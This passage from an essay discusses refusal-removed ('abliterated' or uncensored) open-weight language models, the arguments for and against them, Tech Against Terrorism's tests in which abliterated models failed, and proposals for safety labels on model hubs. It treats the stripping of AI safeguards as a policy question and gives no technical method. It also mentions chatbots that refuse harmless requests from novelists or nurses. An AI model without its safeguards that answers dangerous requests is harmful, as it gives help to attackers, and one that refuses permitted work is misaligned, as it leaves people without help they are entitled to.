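Other measures might do more against deliberate misuse. NPR mentions early research in which removing material on biological weapons from the training data made a model give harmful information less often. If the original model never learned something, removing its refusals won't reveal it. However, an update on safeguards from the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) still describes technical protections for open-weight models as immature.

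### The case for unrestricted models

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the refusal-removal tool Heretic, makes the broadest case for these models. He told NPR that AI is an information system like a search engine, and that criminals use it because it is a tool. He objects to a very small number of companies deciding what is acceptable, and he believes that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power forever.

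Security researchers have a more practical argument for uncensored models. Security Boulevard's *What is an Uncensored Model and Why Do I Need It* (2025) points out that attackers already have them and argues that defenders need them for work such as penetration testing. The startup Abliteration.ai sells access to uncensored models on this basis. According to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*, its co-founder wants defenders to be able to reproduce harmful behavior and work as fast as possible.

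Some people who worry about altered models also accept that there are good uses for them. Noam Schwartz, who runs an AI security company, mentioned cybersecurity research and catching criminals. Hunter said law enforcement might use one to simulate a terrorist attack.

NPR notes that people complain when ordinary chatbots refuse harmless requests. A novelist who wants a convincing poisoner, or a nurse who needs to know how much of a drug is dangerous, has a reasonable grievance if the model lectures them instead of answering. These complaints are a better argument for making refusals more accurate than for removing them all, because the novelist doesn't need a model that will also help a real poisoner.

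The security argument is strongest when the provider knows who its customers are. A company can give its own penetration testers an unrestricted model and record how they use it. According to SC Media, Abliteration.ai lets customers add their own restrictions but does not yet have robust identity checks, so it may have trouble telling a defender from an attacker. SC Media also reports that some security firms prefer to fine-tune existing models themselves.

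### The case for limits

CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism gave more than 130 models hundreds of requests that a terrorist might make. The group scored the models out of 100, giving more weight to the most serious subjects. Every abliterated model failed the test. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97, while an abliterated version scored about 3.

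Three in five of all the models failed a strict standard, which required a score of at least 90 and no complete, specific answers about mass-casualty subjects. A model without a "safety-removed" label is therefore not necessarily safe.

The tests measured whether a model supplied what the researchers asked for, not whether anyone could have used it to carry out an attack. Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models, apart from one extremist chatbot. NPR reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI, but this is weak evidence because it is an anonymous boast.

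There is much better evidence that altered models will answer dangerous questions than that their answers have led to attacks. This is only slightly reassuring, because people can run the models on their own computers, where no one else can see the requests. If someone used one to plan an attack, investigators might learn of it only afterwards, if at all.

Neither side has much reason to oppose accurate labels. Someone who thinks adults should choose their own models should want them to know which model they are choosing. The two sides are more likely to disagree about how hubs use the labels. If hubs used them to decide which models to delete, honest publishers would stop labeling their models, and more models would resemble the mislabeled copy. Weidmann is already preparing in case hubs remove abliterated models. A hub that wants honest disclosure should therefore be careful about penalizing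 publishers for it.

### Would a label advertise the model?

Publishers already advertise that their models don't refuse requests. *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* (Wright, 2026) reports that Abliteration.ai promotes AI that "doesn't say no". The search keywords in the code of its website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, include "uncensored", "no filter" and phrases aimed at people whose requests other companies' models have refused. Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 repositories on Hugging Face that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards.

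A warning would therefore give the open release little new publicity. It could bring more attention to the mislabeled copy and the merge by pointing them out to people who want such models. But those people can already find thousands of others, while an app maker who picks the mislabeled copy has no easy way to discover the mistake. On balance, labeling both seems worthwhile.

The label's wording could affect whether it attracts people to the model. "Uncensored" sounds like a benefit, and some people may take "dangerous" as a recommendation. A plain result, such as "refused 6 of 100 test requests; the original refused 92", is less exciting and more informative. A hub could also show the label on the model's page without letting people search by it, although this would make the label less useful to employers who want to compile a blocklist.

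### Who could issue the label

Chae and colleagues come closest to a workable scheme. They examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 99.6% had a model card, but only 75.2% had fields specifically about safety and 21.2% mentioned an acceptable use policy. They propose a standard "safety card" that would state which models a new model came from, what shaped its safety behavior, and how it behaved under realistic attempts at misuse. Hubs could reward good documentation with badges and better visibility, and could restrict or remove models repeatedly linked to documented misuse.

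They also discuss the objection that mandatory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often fail to inform anyone. They answer that model cards are for developers, who know more than ordinary consumers. This is fairly convincing for the merge, since the likely readers of its model card are developers. But a model card doesn't help the app's users, who need a notice in the app itself.

Each group that could issue labels has weaknesses. Publishers know what they did to a model, but the publisher of a mislabeled copy won't admit what it did. Hubs can see how models are linked, but they would rule on appeals against their own decisions. Security vendors have long experience with disputed labels, but any that also sell protection against AI misuse would gain from making models sound dangerous.

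A government could require labels by law, but people might reasonably fear how it would define safety. In *Well-Intentioned but Dangerous* (2026), a podcast from the German research center MCML, Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann discuss how mechanisms that protect people from harmful AI output can also be used for censorship. If a developer trained a model to refuse questions about a political protest and somebody removed that refusal, a test that counted all refusals alike would give the altered model the same label as one that now helps people build weapons. The label should therefore list the subjects on which refusals have changed, so readers can judge whether the change matters.

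Dividing the work probably makes sense. Publishers would declare what they had changed, and hubs would copy the declaration to every derivative they could identify. Independent testers would check popular models and any that drew complaints. Employers and app makers would decide which models to allow. Testers should keep some test requests private so that publishers can't train a model just to pass, but show the relevant ones to a publisher who appeals. The publisher could then run them on the original and altered models and point out any mistakes the tester had made.
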